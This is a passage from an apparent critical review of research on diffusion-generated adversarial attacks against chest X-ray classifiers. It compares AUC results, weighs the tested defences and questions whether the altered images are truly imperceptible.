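The diffusion attack lowered the AUC most in every row, to between 0.3885 and 0.5646 for atelectasis and between 0.4441 and 0.4878 for 15 diseases. It caused both missed and false diagnoses. In the published examples, one classifier's prediction changed from fluid around the lung to emphysema, and the same classifier assigned a disease to three X-rays labelled as normal.

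The comparison with the other attacks is less convincing. PGD did less damage than FGSM in three of the six rows, which suggests that PGD was not working properly. Pal and colleagues do not give a budget for either attack. The diffusion attack also failed on many images. If it had succeeded on every image in the atelectasis task, every diseased X-ray would have scored below every healthy one, and the AUC would have been zero.

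### How the defences fared

Pal and colleagues tested two filters and adversarial training. The undefended scores match those of EfficientNet on the 15-disease task, where the AUC without an attack was 0.7989.

| Attack | No defence | Smoothing | JPEG | Adversarial training, 50% attacked images | Adversarial training, 75% attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.5232 | 0.5360 | 0.5246 | 0.5681 | 0.5813 |
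| PGD | 0.4959 | 0.5118 | 0.5329 | 0.5769 | 0.5985 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.5080 | 0.5120 | 0.5247 | 0.5749 | 0.5991 |
| Diffusion | 0.4441 | 0.4578 | 0.4646 | 0.4937 | 0.5362 |

Smoothing recovered about 4% of the AUC lost to the diffusion attack, and JPEG compression recovered about 6%. Adversarial training recovered 14% with the smaller share of attacked images in the training set and 26% with the larger share, but even the larger share raised the AUC only to 0.5362, which is barely better than guessing.

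Pal and colleagues suggest that defences against pixel-level noise may be inadequate for generated images. Their results do not show that the filters did poorly because the images were generated, since the filters hardly helped against pixel-level noise either. Smoothing raised the AUC by 0.013 under FGSM and by 0.014 under the diffusion attack. Pal and colleagues do not state the blur width or JPEG quality, so the filters may have been too weak for any of the attacks. They also do not report how the defences affected unattacked X-rays.

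They did not test a diffusion purifier, which might work poorly for a different reason. A purifier makes an image more realistic, but these images already come from a model that generates realistic images. Athalye and colleagues found a similar weakness in Defense-GAN, whose generator could produce misleading images.

### Whether the altered X-rays count as imperceptibly perturbed

A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered X-rays in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the multi-disease task. Pal and colleagues call this an initial assessment and recommend repeating it with several radiologists.

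A perturbation can leave the diagnosis unchanged and still be visible. Shi and colleagues asked specialists whether two images were identical, but Pal and colleagues report no such test. They report an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.9080 for the diffusion attack, higher than the 0.8124 for their PGD images, but this comparison depends on the PGD budget, which they don't report. With the usual SSIM constants, random changes of plus or minus 2 grey levels give an SSIM of about 0.94 in a flat region, and higher where the image has texture. By this measure, the diffusion attack changed the X-rays more than a typical small-budget perturbation would.

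Yin and colleagues refer to a "content preserving" attack, which may be visible as long as the image still shows the same thing. In one of their examples, a visible wave pattern reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 10% but left the objects recognisable. Most of the altered X-rays also appear to preserve content, but about a quarter of those in the multi-disease task may not. If an alteration removes the visible signs of fluid around a lung, a classifier that reports no fluid is correct about the altered image. Counting its answer as an error would overstate the attack's effectiveness, and no filter could restore a sign of disease that is no longer in the image.

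The 26.2% figure for changed readings may also exaggerate the problem. If a reading counted as changed when any of 15 findings changed, and the findings changed independently, the rate would be about 2% per finding, lower than the 4.1% for atelectasis. Some readings might have changed anyway, because doctors do not always read the same X-ray the same way twice. A fair comparison would include two controls that Pal and colleagues do not report: unaltered X-rays read twice, and X-rays passed through Stable Diffusion with an ordinary prompt.

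Changed readings are unlikely to explain the whole fall in AUC. Suppose the alterations reversed the correct answer for every disease in a share $c$ of the images, spread evenly between sick and healthy patients, and the classifier remained as good as before at reading what the images showed. If its original AUC was $A$, the AUC measured with the old labels would be

$$0.5 + (1-2c)(A-0.5).$$

With $c = 0.262$ and $A = 0.7989$, the result is 0.64, well above the 0.4441 that Pal and colleagues measured for EfficientNet. So the classifier probably also failed on many X-rays that the clinician read the same way as before.

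*CoRPA* (2025) departs further from the original scan, generating a new chest X-ray rather than slightly changing the patient's own. It changes clinical concepts taken from a radiology report, writes a new report from them and produces an image to match. The altered report may describe a different disease, so an evaluator would need a radiologist to diagnose each generated image afresh before counting the classifier's answer as wrong.
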